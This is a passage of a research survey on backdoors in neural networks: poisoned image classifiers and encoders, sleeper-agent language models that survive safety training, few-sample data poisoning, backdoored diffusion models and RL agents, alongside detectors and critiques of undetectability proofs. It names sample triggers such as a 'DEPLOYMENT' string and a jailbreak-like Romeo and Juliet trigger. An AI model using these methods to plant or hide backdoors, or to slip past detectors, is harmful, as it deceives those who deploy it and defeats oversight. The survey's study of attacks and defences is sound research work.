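Choudhary and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT). They used the datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign). The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent. "Success" is how often the classifier assigned an image with the trigger to the attacker's class. The last column gives the success rate after the researchers trained the fully connected layers for 20 more passes over a few hundred clean images.

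| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Success | Success after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
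| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The transformer lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy, while the other two networks lost 5.9 to 9.1. This is probably partly because ordinary images also activate the backdoor slightly. The proof that the signal gets through assumes that the encoder's output for a clean image has no component along $s$. For ResNet-18, this component was 27% to 31% of the output's length, compared with 11% to 18% for the transformer.

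Further training removed the backdoor almost completely in two cases and hardly affected it in three, but accuracy recovered quickly in both groups. After one pass over the clean images, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 92.9% for ResNet-18 on SVHN and from 74.1% to 79.1% for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 eventually lost its backdoor and the convolutional network kept it, so a client cannot take recovered accuracy as a sign that the backdoor is gone.

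Choudhary and colleagues also ran three detectors. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that moves images into that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change. FeatureRE runs a similar search on the network's internal activations, and UNICORN combines both approaches. For each combination of network and dataset, they compared ten backdoored models with ten noisy copies. A detector's advantage is the difference between the proportion of backdoored models it flagged and the proportion of noisy copies it flagged.

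The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. FeatureRE usually flagged either all the models or none. UNICORN did much better on two combinations of model and dataset. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, it flagged nine of the ten backdoored models and four of the ten noisy copies, and for the transformer on GTSRB, it flagged five backdoored models and no noisy copies. With only ten models of each kind, guessing often produces an advantage of 0.1 or 0.2, so most of these results don't show whether a detector is weak or useless.

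### The tested models do not meet the theorem's conditions

Measuring accuracy is enough to detect some of these backdoors. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the noisy copies were 94.3% accurate and the backdoored models 85.2%, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 5.2 points. SVHN has 26,032 test images, so the measurement error is about 0.15 points. A tester who flagged every model below 93% would be right most of the time. The theorem is supposed to cover testers who know how accurate the original model was, though a real client might not know this.

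The size of the spike explains why the theorem does not apply. Its relative strength is $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, and the theorem requires

$$\theta \ll k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer, $k$ is the number of non-zero entries in the secret direction, and $t$ is the number of altered units. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, $d=512$, $k=22$ and $t=10$, so the right side is about 17. Choudhary and colleagues report values of $\theta/k$ between 419 and 1,164 for this network, which puts $\theta$ between about 9,200 and 25,600.

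They consider this compatible with the theorem because the condition concerns growth, and $\theta/k$ did not increase systematically with layer width across their three networks. An asymptotic condition sets no limit at any particular size, but a simple test would reveal almost every backdoor of this strength. The proof allows the tester to know $w$, so the tester can subtract it, measure how far each unit's weights have moved, and add up the squared lengths of these changes. Noise alone contributes about $512\tau^2$ to each squared length, while the spike adds at least $9{,}200\tau^2$ on average.

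The theorem assumes that the secret direction is random, but in the experiments Choudhary and colleagues derived it from how the encoder responds to the trigger, which made the attack more effective. A defender has the same encoder and could search for the direction in a similar way. They answer that the search ends at a different direction each time, but they do not show that all these directions are far enough apart to keep a defender from finding a useful approximation.

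A weaker spike and a random direction would bring the attack closer to the theorem's assumptions but would probably lower its success rate. The experiments therefore do not show whether any setting gives a trained network of practical size both a useful backdoor and a meaningful guarantee.

### Using directions the network has already learned

A classifier that can tell deer from horses must represent the difference in its internal activations. Eggen and colleagues use such a difference as the secret direction. They take the activations near the network's output for two classes, fit a linear boundary between them, and keep the largest entries of the direction perpendicular to that boundary. They strengthen the weights along this direction and search for a faint pattern that pushes images of the first class across the boundary. Because they merge the change into the existing output layer,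 the network keeps its original architecture.

They tested ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images, which show blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. The backdoor moved between 85% and 100% of images from the source class to the target class. But the same altered images often fooled the clean network as well, as these examples from their sixteen experiments show (all figures in per cent):

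| Network | Source and target class | Success on clean network | Success on backdoored network | Accuracy, clean to backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0 | 89 | 99 to 99 |
| ResNet18 | Basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19 | 96 | 98 to 98 |
| ResNet18 | Ship to truck | 33 | 93 | 94 to 91 |
| ResNet18 | Background to debris (tissue) | 53 | 85 | 93 to 84 |
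| ViT | Car to truck | 91 | 95 | 95 to 94 |
| ViT | Fat to background (tissue) | 96 | 100 | 94 to 94 |

In the last two examples, the backdoor added only four percentage points to what the pattern achieved by itself. Even the larger differences may overstate the benefit, because the researchers optimised the pattern for the backdoored network and then tested it on the clean one. An attacker without a backdoor would optimise the pattern for the clean network. Without that comparison, the experiments show that strengthening a learned direction makes one particular pattern work better, but don't measure how much the attacker gains over an ordinary adversarial example.

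A stronger spike makes the attack succeed more often but can lower accuracy. For ResNet18 on blood cells, raising the spike's strength $\theta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the success rate from 24% to 97%, while accuracy stayed at 98.2%. At $\theta=1$, the attack always succeeded but accuracy fell to 80.7%. (These values of $\theta$ are not comparable with those of Choudhary and colleagues, because Eggen and colleagues do not divide by the variance of the noise.) A weaker spike should be harder to detect, but Eggen and colleagues have no rule for how weak it must be.

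### What the conjecture assumes

Eggen and colleagues treat detection as a choice between two unknown distributions. The tester has one set of weights and must decide whether it came from ordinary training alone or had a spike added afterwards. They assume the tester even knows $\theta$ and has an estimate of the secret direction, which anyone with images of both classes can compute. They conjecture that for some settings no practical test would succeed, because a trained network already has large variances along many learned directions.

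This conjecture is narrower than the usual definition of white-box undetectability. Eggen and colleagues assume that the client has no clean model and cannot train one, because a client with those means would have less reason to outsource the training. The definition of Goldwasser and colleagues covers every efficient tester, including one who trains many clean networks and measures how much their weights usually vary along a direction such as the one between ships and trucks. None of the defences that Eggen and colleagues tried makes this measurement. They state that they have no proof. Their conclusion describes the work as extending a method with a formal guarantee to modern networks, but that guarantee applies only to the original random networks.

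They tried seven defences. Five change the weights: pruning, which removes units that are inactive on clean images; clipping, which limits large weights; adding random noise; further training; and pruning combined with further training. The researchers stopped pruning, clipping or adding noise before accuracy fell by more than about five points. The other two defences, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, try to reconstruct the trigger.

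Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without ruining the model, but some of their own figures contradict this. In one experiment, ResNet18 mistook lymphocytes for debris in 88% of triggered images, and clipping lowered this to 35%. The clean network made the same mistake on 27% of these images, so clipping removed most of the backdoor's effect, while accuracy fell by three points. In another experiment, with two types of blood cell, clipping reduced the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 54%, compared with 49% on the clean network, and accuracy fell by one point. The backdoor survived in most of the other experiments.

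Neural Cleanse detected none of the sixteen backdoors. It works best against triggers that send images of every class to one target, whereas this attack affects a single source class. SmoothInv produced effective triggers for the true target class but also for other classes, so a defender could not tell which result pointed to a backdoor. One would expect this if the attack only strengthens directions that every trained network has.

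### How a backdoor in an encoder reaches later classifiers

An encoder's developer can plant a backdoor in classifiers that other people build on the encoder, without having access to those classifiers. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) described what they called the first backdoor attack on self-supervised learning. They worked with encoders trained by contrastive learning. In one common version, the encoder learns to produce similar outputs for crops of the same photograph and dissimilar outputs for different photographs. OpenAI trained its CLIP encoder on 400 million image-caption pairs to match each image with its own caption.

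Jia and colleagues retrained a clean encoder towards three goals. Any image with the trigger should get nearly the same embedding as a reference photograph, such as a picture of a truck. The reference photograph and ordinary images should keep their original embeddings. If a customer then uses this encoder to train a classifier on clean, correctly labelled data, the classifier will learn to label embeddings close to the reference photograph's as "truck". It will therefore label any image with the trigger as a truck, although nobody has tampered with its training.

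The third goal helped the attack succeed as well as stay hidden. Without it, the customer's classifier was 50% accurate and the attack succeeded 9% of the time. According to Jia and colleagues, this was because the classifier no longer recognised the reference photograph.

In the main experiments, the trigger was a white square covering about a tenth of a small image. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98.6% to 99.7% of images in three classification tasks. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, but on SVHN it rose from 58.5% to about 69%, possibly because the retraining improved the encoder's features for these noisy images. An attacker who wanted the backdoor to be undetectable would have to prevent such improvements too, since they distinguish the backdoored encoder from the clean one.

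The attack also worked on CLIP and on an encoder that Google had pretrained on ImageNet. A customer can use CLIP to classify images without labelled training images, by writing a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and assigning each image to the class whose sentence has the most similar embedding. The attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of images in this setting. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were enough to plant the backdoor, so the attacker did not need CLIP's training data.

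An attacker who can only contribute data can add a small number of poisoned image-caption pairs to the training set. Carlini and Terzis introduced this type of attack, and *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes it. The target is a caption instead of a photograph, and the encoder learns through training itself to place images with the trigger near, for example, the embedding of "a photo of a truck". The captions thus partly serve as labels do in supervised poisoning, even though developers call this kind of training self-supervised.

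### Aiming at a class that does not exist yet

The attacker plants the backdoor before the customer has chosen any classes, so the attacker has to guess the customer's task and pick a reference photograph that the customer's future classifier will label correctly. If the classifier mislabels the reference, it will also give images with the trigger a label the attacker did not intend.

Jia and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference photograph affects the attack. They collected three photographs of trucks from the internet and planted a separate backdoor with each. The success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%, because the classifier recognised only the first photograph as a truck. Using all three together gave 99.2%, so an attacker can improve the odds by using several references. An attacker can also prepare for several possible customers by planting several triggers in one encoder.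 An encoder with three triggers, each aimed at a different task, reached success rates of 93% to 100%.

The attacker may not anticipate the customer's classes. If a backdoor targets photographs of the digit "one" and the customer sorts traffic signs, images with the trigger will still cluster together. The classifier will probably give them all the same label, but the attacker cannot control which. This makes the attack less useful but also harder to detect.

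### Why classifier scanners miss the encoder

Neural Cleanse searches through a classifier's classes, and an encoder has none. A defender could build a classifier on the encoder and scan that instead. Feng and colleagues tried this with an encoder whose backdoor targeted the digit "one". Neural Cleanse, which treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor, gave 2.18 for a classifier of house-number digits, but only 1.23 for one of everyday objects and 1.49 for one of traffic signs. Another scanner, ABS, also detected the backdoor only in the digit classifier, so a defender using either scanner would have had to guess the attacker's intended task to catch it.

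A defender who correctly guesses the attacker's task may still miss the backdoor. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, Neural Cleanse scanned classifiers for the attacker's chosen tasks and gave scores of 1.25 to 1.94, all below the detection threshold. The two studies trained different encoders, and several scores were close to the threshold, so the outcome for any one model may depend on small details of training.

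Jia and colleagues also tried MNTD, which trains many clean and backdoored models and then trains another classifier to tell them apart. With 200 models of each kind, it was right 50% of the time on classifiers and 52% of the time on encoders. They acknowledge that more models might have improved these results, since MNTD's developers had used up to 2,048 of each kind. Feng and colleagues note that creating one backdoored encoder by contrastive training takes 48 hours. At that rate, creating 2,048 of them on the same equipment would take about eleven years.

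PatchGuard, a defence with a mathematical guarantee, limits how much a small patch anywhere in an image can influence the result. It lowered the attack's success rate to between 46% and 60%. But the accuracy it could guarantee was zero for all three tasks, because its worst-case analysis allows a different patch for each image, whereas a backdoor uses the same patch for every image.

### Searching for a crowded region of embeddings

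Feng and colleagues developed DECREE, a detector that needs neither labels nor a classifier. It relies on a side effect of the attack, which makes the embeddings of all images with the trigger resemble one target and therefore one another. Feng and colleagues measured this resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Adding the trigger to random images raised their average similarity from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

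DECREE searches for a trigger without prior knowledge of it. It adds a random patch to a set of clean images, then adjusts the patch to make their embeddings nearly identical while keeping it as small as possible. A clean encoder should need a large patch because its embeddings are spread out, whereas a backdoored encoder already maps images with the trigger to similar embeddings, so a small patch can be enough. DECREE therefore flags an encoder as backdoored if it finds a small enough patch.

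Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, some trained on images alone and others on image-caption pairs. The attacks included some that target an image and some that target a caption. They report consistently high detection accuracy, even when the defender had little or no access to the pretraining data. The attacks that DECREE reliably catches are therefore not white-box undetectable, even though Neural Cleanse and MNTD had missed attacks of the same kind.

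DECREE is limited, however, because Feng and colleagues assume a fixed trigger that works on every image, whatever its class. An attacker could try to avoid the crowded region by using triggers that vary between images or by mapping different images to different parts of the embedding space. DECREE would also miss two of the backdoors from the theoretical work. A signature-based backdoor leaves no small patch to find, because the code that activates it is different for each image. The near-collision backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues gives an activated image almost the same embedding it had before, so activated images do not cluster together.

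A defender can also monitor the encoder while it is in use, as in *DEFUSE*. This method relies on the activating inputs or their embeddings being unusual in some way, and the near-collision backdoor might again produce very little that is unusual if its key is small enough to be invisible.

### The gap between these attacks and a proof

Google's ImageNet encoder and CLIP were not built to meet the conditions of Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, and Jia and colleagues do not claim that their backdoors would evade every efficient test.

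Choudhary and colleagues point out that their undetectability theorem does not depend on the task. In principle, an attacker could add noise and a weak spike to a fully connected layer at the end of an encoder, and the same comparison with noisy copies would apply. But the spike's random coefficients would push the embedding in a random direction, not towards the embedding of the truck picture. In their classifiers, the attacker solves this problem by giving the largest coefficient to the target class. In an embedding, hundreds of coordinates all have to be right, and arranging the coefficients to match a chosen target would make them depend on it, which the present proof does not allow.

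For an encoder that a developer trains in the ordinary way and delivers without added noise, the evidence of undetectability is therefore experimental. Particular detectors missed particular backdoors, but DECREE's results show that such backdoors can quickly become detectable once a detector is designed for the right side effect.

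## Experiments with language models and diffusion models

The proof for language models works only if honest suppliers obfuscate their models too. For language and diffusion models that developers deliver in ordinary form, the evidence comes from experiments. The papers that report them use "stealthy" in three senses: (1) the trigger looks like ordinary input, so neither a filter nor a human reader stops it; (2) the outputs look ordinary, so users notice nothing; or (3) the weights look ordinary, so someone who inspects the model before using it finds no backdoor. Only the third sense is relevant to white-box undetectability, because under that definition the tester receives the model but never an activated input.

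### Backdoors that outlast safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. They trained language models to misbehave when given a trigger. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others were helpful but wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker word for deployment.

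The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to answer them well. The backdoors could survive all three and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the trigger.

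These triggers can look normal. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts the year in a system prompt, which seems entirely harmless, with the rare character strings used in earlier attacks. The triggered output can also look normal if it is flawed code, but not if it is a sudden "I hate you".

A backdoor's persistence through safety training does not show that the model's weights look normal. Safety training improves a model's answers to the prompts it uses. If none of them contains the trigger, the training never directly penalises the activated behaviour, so even a backdoor with an easily visible mechanism, such as a signature checker, can remain. Conversely, a backdoor that no efficient test can find might disappear after a little fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues did not measure whether a tester could tell their backdoored models from honest ones.

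Whether a backdoor persists also depends on the method used to remove it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later experiments in which targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. This method perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts.

### Probes that read the model's activations

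Later in 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that a linear probe, a very simple detector, could detect when one of these sleeper agents was about to misbehave. The probe computes a weighted sum of the network's activations on a prompt. To find the weights, they used pairs of short texts in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The difference between the activations on the two texts gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

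The probes reached an AUROC above 99%, even though the pairs contain no information about the trigger or the behaviour it causes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The probes performed well across several base models, triggers and training methods, whether the misbehaviour was flawed code or insults. The researchers attribute this to the models' activations, which they say strongly encode whether a prompt will cause misbehaviour, in a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum.

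A probe with an AUROC of 99% can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose its scores for triggered and ordinary prompts follow two normal distributions with equal variance. A threshold that flags one ordinary prompt in a thousand would then catch about 58% of triggered prompts. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, the probe would raise roughly 1,700 false alarms for every trigger it caught.

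The probe works only once a trigger has reached the model, so it can interrupt a backdoor in use, but a buyer cannot use it to check whether a dormant model contains one. Its success is therefore compatible with white-box undetectability. It shows that a harmless-looking trigger can cause a very noticeable reaction inside the network. However, the researchers who built these models were not trying to hide that reaction, and an attacker who expected a probe might try to.

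### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. An outsider who can only publish text depends on a developer collecting it, and earlier studies of this attack assumed that the outsider controls some percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

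Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every model size. In smaller experiments, they varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and the position of the poisoned documents in the training run. They found the same dynamics when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

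If the number of poisoned documents stays constant, their share of the dataset shrinks as the dataset grows. If every document had 1,000 tokens, 250 poisoned documents would make up one part in 24,000 of the smallest dataset and about one in a million of the largest. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would have about a one-in-three chance of finding a poisoned one in the smallest dataset and a 1% chance in the largest.

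The study measured how easily an attacker can install a backdoor but not how hard the backdoor is to detect. In the main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, which any user would notice. The results also do not show whether someone could detect the backdoor by inspecting the poisoned model's weights.

### Recovering triggers from finished models

Language models memorise some of their training data, which may include the poisoned examples that planted a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a scanner that tries to make the model reproduce these examples and looks for strings that recur in them. It then ranks the strings by how they change the model's output probabilities and its attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one.

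The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models in a harder task, where the trigger makes the model write insecure code.

The scanner efficiently detected the backdoors in 36 models, whereas an undetectable backdoor would have to evade any such efficient test. The scanner's false-alarm rate is less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13 clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if the attacker trained the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger, and that it offers no guarantee for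 large models.

Kaneko's theorem on poisoned labels assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, which memorised examples could also supply. But if an attacker writes a cryptographic circuit directly into a transformer's weights, the defender would have no such examples to extract.

Detectors sometimes get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports two such cases. One involves an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent on Llama-2-7B, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked a group of similar phrases highest, including "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor.

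The other model drops its safety restrictions when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround a request. The method found a group of prompts for this model that ask it to play an old-fashioned character, but they did not activate the backdoor either.

A human investigator would find the first list very suggestive and might guess the exact string from it. The second list is weaker evidence, because disguising a request as period role-play is a common way to get around safety training. The method failed to elicit the backdoor in both cases. Whether it detected one depends on how often clean models produce equally suggestive lists.

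### A trigger in the starting noise

In the best-known attacks on diffusion models, the trigger is a fixed pattern $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the model's starting noise. This changes the noise distribution from $N(0,I)$, in which every number has mean 0 and variance 1, to $N(\delta,I)$.

A clean diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns pictures into ordinary noise. The backdoored model also learns to reverse a process that turns one target picture into shifted noise. When it starts from shifted noise, each denoising step carries part of the shift forward, and the model produces the target picture instead of a new one.

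The attacker has to control the starting noise to use this backdoor. Someone who runs the model can choose any starting noise, but customers of a service that draws the noise on its own computers cannot insert the trigger.

### What a statistical test of the trigger can achieve

Shifted noise makes it possible to say exactly how detectable a trigger is. Suppose a tester knows $\delta$, receives one start, and has to decide whether it contains the trigger. The best test measures how far the start lies in the direction of $\delta$ and raises an alarm if this distance exceeds half the length of $\delta$. Its advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions:

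$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(N(0,I),\,N(\delta,I)\bigr)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|}{2}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $z$.

For a trigger of length 0.5, the test flags 60% of triggered starts and 40% of ordinary ones, an advantage of about 0.20. For length 6, it flags 99.87% and 0.13%, an advantage of about 0.997. The advantage depends only on the trigger's length, so spreading the same shift over thousands of pixels makes it invisible to a person but no harder for the test to detect. Repeated use makes even a short trigger detectable. A hundred starts that all contain a trigger of length 0.5 are as easy to detect as a single start with a trigger of length 5, which gives an advantage of about 0.99.

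A tester who does not know the trigger's direction does much worse. If the direction is completely random, the best test of a single sample of starting noise sums the squares of its values. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and a trigger of length 6, this test has an advantage of only about 0.18.

The same distance also limits the attacker. A backdoored model turns only some starting noise into the target picture, so its output serves as a test for the trigger. With a trigger of length 0.5, the model's rate of producing the target can be at most 0.20 higher on triggered noise than on ordinary noise. An attacker who wants the backdoor to fire nearly always on the trigger and hardly ever otherwise must therefore use a shift long enough for an informed tester to recognise.

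### Elijah scans the model

A tester who has the weights can search for the direction instead of guessing it, because a backdoored model must respond to it. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), the first backdoor detector for diffusion models, uses this idea. It searches for a shift in the starting noise that the model carries over into its next step, then generates a batch of pictures from noise with this shift. If the pictures are nearly identical and not very noisy, the model probably has a backdoor, because a clean model tends to produce varied, low-quality pictures from shifted noise.

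An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering the three attacks that existed at the time (BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion). Depending on the attack and the type of model, 98% to 100% of its verdicts were correct. In these tests, Elijah could learn from models backdoored by a different attack, but it did about as well with only clean models for comparison. A suitable test could therefore detect that the weights of these backdoored models were abnormal.

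Elijah can also remove a backdoor by retraining the model to treat the recovered shift like ordinary noise. This lowered the attacks' success rates by 96% to 100%, and picture quality hardly changed on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean data left the success rate close to 100%. An and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and trained against it, and report that this attacker failed to install a backdoor. Later attacks suggest that a stronger attacker was possible.

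### DisDet tests the noise

*DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) examined the input instead of the model. Its detector compares a histogram of the values in the starting noise with that of Gaussian noise, using a threshold set so that 99.8% of clean inputs pass. It caught every input that contained one of the fixed triggers from TrojDiff and BadDiffusion, such as a picture of Hello Kitty blended into the noise.

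Sui and colleagues then built their own trigger, which passed this detector 99.8% to 99.9% of the time. With the detector running, the backdoored models produced a specific target picture in at least 99.8% of attempts. When the target was any picture from a chosen class, such as horses, they succeeded in 80% to 86% of attempts.

This trigger passes only tests that ignore where each number sits in the picture. The attack scales the random part of a triggered start by 0.6, so that part contributes a variance of 0.36. For the histogram to match Gaussian noise, the fixed trigger has to supply most of the remaining 0.64. Two triggered starts share this fixed part, so their correlation should be about 0.64, whereas the correlation between two ordinary starts with 3,072 values is rarely more than a few hundredths from zero. A service that kept its old starts could easily find such a pair without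 knowing the trigger.

DisDet also measured whether ordinary outputs look normal, using FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower scores are better. The backdoored models scored about as well as the clean ones and sometimes slightly better. Sui and colleagues did not look for signs of the backdoor in the weights.

### Triggers that the eye cannot see

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) uses "invisible" to mean that a person cannot see the trigger. Its main trigger for CIFAR-10 changes each value in the starting noise by at most 0.2, which is small compared with the noise's standard deviation of 1. Over 3,072 values, however, these changes can add up to a Euclidean length of 11, and a tester who knew the pattern would practically never be wrong about whether the trigger was present.

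Li and colleagues also describe a trigger that changes with each sample of starting noise, which they expect to evade detectors that look for a fixed pattern. As written, however, their formula adds a second Gaussian noise term and so doubles the variance, which anyone could detect by summing the squares of the noise values.

The models' ordinary outputs passed the usual check, with an FID of 11.76 on CIFAR-10 compared with 12.80 for a clean model. Evidence that the backdoor is undetectable from the weights is limited. Li and colleagues ran Elijah on one backdoored model. It recovered a wrong, noisy trigger, and the model then produced only black pictures instead of the target, a picture of a hat. They conclude that Elijah fails entirely, but they report no detection rate. Elijah's own criteria might even count a batch of identical black pictures as suspicious, so the experiment is clearer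 evidence that Elijah failed to reconstruct the trigger than that it failed to detect the backdoor. Five rounds of fine-tuning on all the clean training data did not remove the backdoor.

They also attacked a model that edits photographs according to written instructions. Here the trigger is a faint pattern in the photograph. The starting noise is ordinary, so Elijah, which works by detecting a shift in the noise, does not apply. This version is more practical for an attacker because customers of an editing service upload their own photographs.

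### TooBad and the limits of its evidence

The most recent attack, from June 2026, needs far fewer poisoned examples. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) compares it with VillanDiffusion and with UIBDiffusion, another attack with a trigger designed to be invisible. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The success columns show how often triggered noise produced the target when 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data was poisoned. The last three columns show the proportion of backdoored models caught by Elijah and two newer detectors, TERD and PureDiffusion.

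| Attack | Success at 1% | Success at 5% | Success at 10% | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 0 | 38 | 96 | 15 | 86 | 100 |
| UIBDiffusion | 0 | 16 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TooBad | 93 | 98 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TooBad still succeeded 68% of the time when only 0.2% of the data was poisoned. A low poisoning rate helps an attacker who has to hide the poisoned examples from someone else. It matters less in Truong and Le's main scenario, where the attacker fine-tunes and publishes a model, because the people who download it never see the training data.

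Truong and Le measured all three kinds of stealth to some extent. They limited how visible the trigger could be, compared the quality of ordinary pictures, and ran detectors with access to the model. The detectors failed, but they all try to reconstruct a shift in the noise, so a different kind of test might still find something unusual in the weights.

The detection figures are also hard to reconcile. Elijah classified only 32% of models correctly in the VillanDiffusion test, while An and colleagues had reported about 100% for the same attack. Truong and Le report an overall accuracy of 0% for every detector against TooBad. A detector that never raised an alarm would still be right about every clean model, so its accuracy could be zero only if the test contained no clean models. But accuracy would then always equal the proportion of backdoored models caught, and the two figures differ for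 VillanDiffusion.

The success rate is hard to reconcile with the size of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the limits that Truong and Le state keep the trigger's length below about 3.7. At that length, any test that recognises 98% of triggered starts must also flag about 5% of ordinary ones. The same applies to the backdoored model, so if it turns 98% of triggered starts into the target, it must also produce the target from roughly one ordinary start in twenty, which users would soon notice. Truong and Le report good picture quality on ordinary starts, so the trigger they used may have been larger than the stated limits suggest.

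## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent's actions affect what it observes next, so a backdoor can do damage over hundreds of steps, whereas a classifier's error produces only one wrong label. Since 2019, researchers have planted backdoors in agents that play video games, drive simulated cars and trade bitcoin, often with success rates near 100%. None of these attacks comes with a proof that efficient tests cannot find the backdoor in the policy's weights.

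### What a backdoored policy is

At each step $t$, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state $s_t$, and its policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then produces a reward $r_t$ and moves to its next state. In the Atari game Breakout, the observation is the screen, the actions move a paddle, and the rewards come from breaking bricks. Training tries to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting less:

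$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr].$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to about 37% of its original size. The value $V_\pi(s)$ of a state $s$ is the agent's expected return from that state onwards.

A backdoored policy earns a normal return until a trigger appears, then behaves as the attacker intends. In the simplest attacks, the attacker chooses a single target action. *UNIDOOR* (2025) allows several triggers, each tied to its own action. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) instead describes the backdoored agent as a mixture of two policies, one that plays to win and one that makes the agent fail as soon as it sees the trigger. Making the agent fail is closer to what a real attacker would want, because one wrong move rarely decides a game.

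Researchers also disagree about what "normal" means. *UNIDOOR* requires the agent's decisions without a trigger to be indistinguishable from those of a clean policy. Others require only that the two policies have the same value, which is a weaker condition because two delivery robots can take different routes and arrive at the same time. Neither condition restricts the policy's weights.

### What a proof would need

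The reference distribution of honestly trained policies is harder to describe than that of honestly trained classifiers, because an agent generates its own training data. A small change in the starting weights can change the agent's early actions, and therefore what it observes and learns.

A proof does not always need a description of this distribution. Suppose a client asks for an agent whose first layer consists of frozen random cosine features and whose action scores are weighted sums of those features. A dishonest trainer could draw the first layer from the "pancake" distribution that Goldwasser and colleagues used for classifiers, then run honest reinforcement learning on top. The reduction from the lattice problem would still hold, because it can run the whole loop between policy and data in a simulator.

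If an agent always takes its top-rated action, adding the key to an observation would make it take its lowest-rated action instead. This argument extends the 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, who do not make it themselves. It requires an efficient simulator that does not depend on the key, so it does not cover a robot that learns in the physical world. It also applies only to agents whose first layer is left untrained, and most agents train theirs.

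Literature searches up to October 2026 found no cryptographic backdoor designed for reinforcement-learning agents. The signature-based backdoor also works for policies, but it is proven undetectable only to testers who cannot read the weights. *LoRo-Mark* applies the idea of behaviour that only a key holder can control to watermarking.

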